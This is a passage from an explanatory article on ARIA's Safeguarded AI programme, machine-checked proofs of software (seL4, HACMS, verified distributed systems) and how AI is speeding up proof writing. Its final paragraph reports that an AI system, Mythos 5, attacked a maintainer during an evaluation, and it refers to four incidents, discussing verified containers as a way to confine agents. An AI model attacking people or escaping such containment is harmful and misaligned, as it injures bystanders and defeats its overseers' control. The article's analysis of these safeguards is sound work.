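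None of these reasons is that the world models proved inadequate. The 2026 thesis still calls for models that combine ordinary probability with Knightian uncertainty, and gives a limit on harm relative to doing nothing as an example of a specification. Ammann also hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. But the cancelled second phase would have tested whether people can model a power grid or a drug supply chain well enough for a useful guarantee, and without it that question is as open as it was in 2024.

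ARIA's first focus is now cybersecurity. In May 2026 it offered £20 million to teams that would use AI to write security software with machine-checked proofs. In each eight-week cycle, a team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, an independent red team attacks it for a week, and the original team spends the last week studying the results and choosing the next target. The first projects were due to start on 1 September.

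By October, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims ranged from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones. It had not yet reported any results from the attacks. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 31 October as the deadline for the next round of proposals, with £2.5 million to £3.5 million available for each team.

### How well people can model a computer

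Choosing cybersecurity makes the modelling problem easier. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), argues that "pure cyber" attacks work only by sending bits to a machine. People designed the machine, so they can in principle describe everything it might do in response. If engineers prove that none of those responses breaks the specification, such attacks have no vulnerability left to exploit.

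The definition leaves out phishing, badly configured systems, tampering by suppliers, and attacks that measure physical effects such as a chip's power use. ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30 to 40% of the total cost of cyberattacks. On that estimate, even perfect proofs about all the world's software would not address the causes of the other 60 to 70%. ARIA acknowledges that other defences are needed for these, and argues that defenders would have more time for them if they no longer had to worry about software bugs.

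Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids and water systems now use. Suppose the requirement is that only the control room can open a plant's valves. The firewall's specification might be to discard any message without a valid digital signature. To show that this specification satisfies the requirement, engineers have to assume that only the control room has the signing key and that every message passes through the firewall. If a technician plugs in a modem to work from home, the second assumption is false, and an attacker can open the valves without breaking the firewall.

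### The helicopter that hackers couldn't take over

The main precedent for ARIA's plan is HACMS, a programme that the American military research agency DARPA ran in the 2010s. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes it. Kathleen Fisher started HACMS and now runs ARIA, so ARIA isn't a neutral judge of the programme's success, but the tests of HACMS were demanding.

Engineers rebuilt critical software on several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. On Little Bird they used seL4, a verified *microkernel*. A microkernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls which programs can use which parts of memory and which devices. DARPA then gave professional hackers six weeks to attack the helicopter, starting from inside one of its computers. The hackers controlled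 the compartment that ran the camera software but couldn't get out of it or interfere with the flight.

The engineers hadn't verified the camera software, which ran on ordinary Linux. They didn't need to, because the proof about seL4 covers every request that a program in a compartment could make, including a hostile one. A car had to crawl to allow for everything a pedestrian might do, but allowing for everything a program might do has very little downside, because the kernel can reject a forbidden request and keep running. The set of possible requests is also known exactly, since seL4's designers defined it.

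The result is strong evidence that engineers can isolate programs from each other on a real machine, but it isn't evidence that the helicopter was safe to fly. The flight software could still have made a bad decision while seL4 isolated it perfectly.

### What the seL4 proof assumes

Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code do exactly what its specification requires. They listed what they had assumed instead of proved:

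- The compiler translates the C code correctly.
- About 600 lines of low-level assembly code are correct.
- The code that starts the kernel is correct.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches (small, fast memories) correctly.
- The hardware works as its makers describe.

Later work removed the first assumption for some processors by proving that the compiled program matches the C code. The assumption about hardware is harder to remove. ARIA notes that chip makers usually describe their processors in prose documents hundreds of pages long, and that the ambiguities become apparent when two chips behave differently. Some devices can also write to memory without going through the processor, so engineers have to disable or otherwise control this.

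In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, an attack that let a program on many common processors read memory it should not have been able to access. It exploited traces that the processor left in its cache when it ran instructions ahead of time, and it worked even if the operating system had no bugs. The usual descriptions of processors left out these traces, much as the designers' model at Thule had left out the moon.

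ARIA wants to extend proofs from source code down to compiled programs and eventually to chip design. With each extension, engineers prove something they previously had to assume. There will always be a lowest layer, though, and evidence about it has to come from testing physical chips.

### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports a search for failures of this kind in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems whose developers had published proofs of correctness. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent with each other even if some crash. The researchers read the code, tested the running systems, and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

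| Where the bug was | Number of bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |
| The verified protocols | 0 |

Chapar's proof, for example, assumed that the network never delivers the same message twice. But the code that connected Chapar to the network used UDP, an internet protocol that sometimes delivers duplicates. A repeated message could therefore make the computers inconsistent, even though the proof was correct for a network that met its assumption.

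All three systems were research prototypes, and the researchers were searching for bugs, so the bug counts don't measure how often verified systems fail in normal use. The bugs' locations are more informative. The proofs seem to have worked, since the researchers found no mistakes in the protocols the developers had verified. Nearly all the bugs came from a small amount of code and text around those protocols.

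This is fairly good news for verified software, because a tester who knows where the assumptions are can concentrate on them. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools that did this and could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Testing whether a network repeats messages takes minutes, but testing an assumption about how often drug factories break down would take far longer, and nobody could run that test on demand.

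### Proofs that AI systems write

Verified software has been rare mainly because it takes so much work to produce. ARIA puts the effort for seL4 at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

AI is quickly reducing the effort this takes. Bursuc and colleagues (2025) gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically. They succeeded on 44% in Verus, which verifies programs written in Rust, and on 27% in Lean, where the programmer usually has to supply more of the proof. The tasks differed between languages, so these rates aren't a direct comparison of the languages. Each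 task was far smaller than seL4. Models have improved a great deal since then.

The same progress helps attackers. ARIA reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. This is a large part of ARIA's case for acting quickly.

The checker rejects faulty proofs, but it can't detect a poor specification, such as Smith's request for two numbers that multiply to give 14. Ammann expects people to shift their attention to specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. The programme is funding tools that would help reviewers find edge cases and hidden assumptions.

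A verified container for AI agents would need the same care. It could guarantee that an agent reaches only the addresses on a permitted list, whatever the agent tries. This guarantee would not have protected the maintainer whom Mythos 5 attacked, because AISI had chosen to allow internet access and the container would have enforced that choice. With an empty list, the container could have prevented the attacks in Anthropic's four incidents. But someone has to write the list correctly, and configuration errors are among the causes ARIA leaves out of pure cyber.
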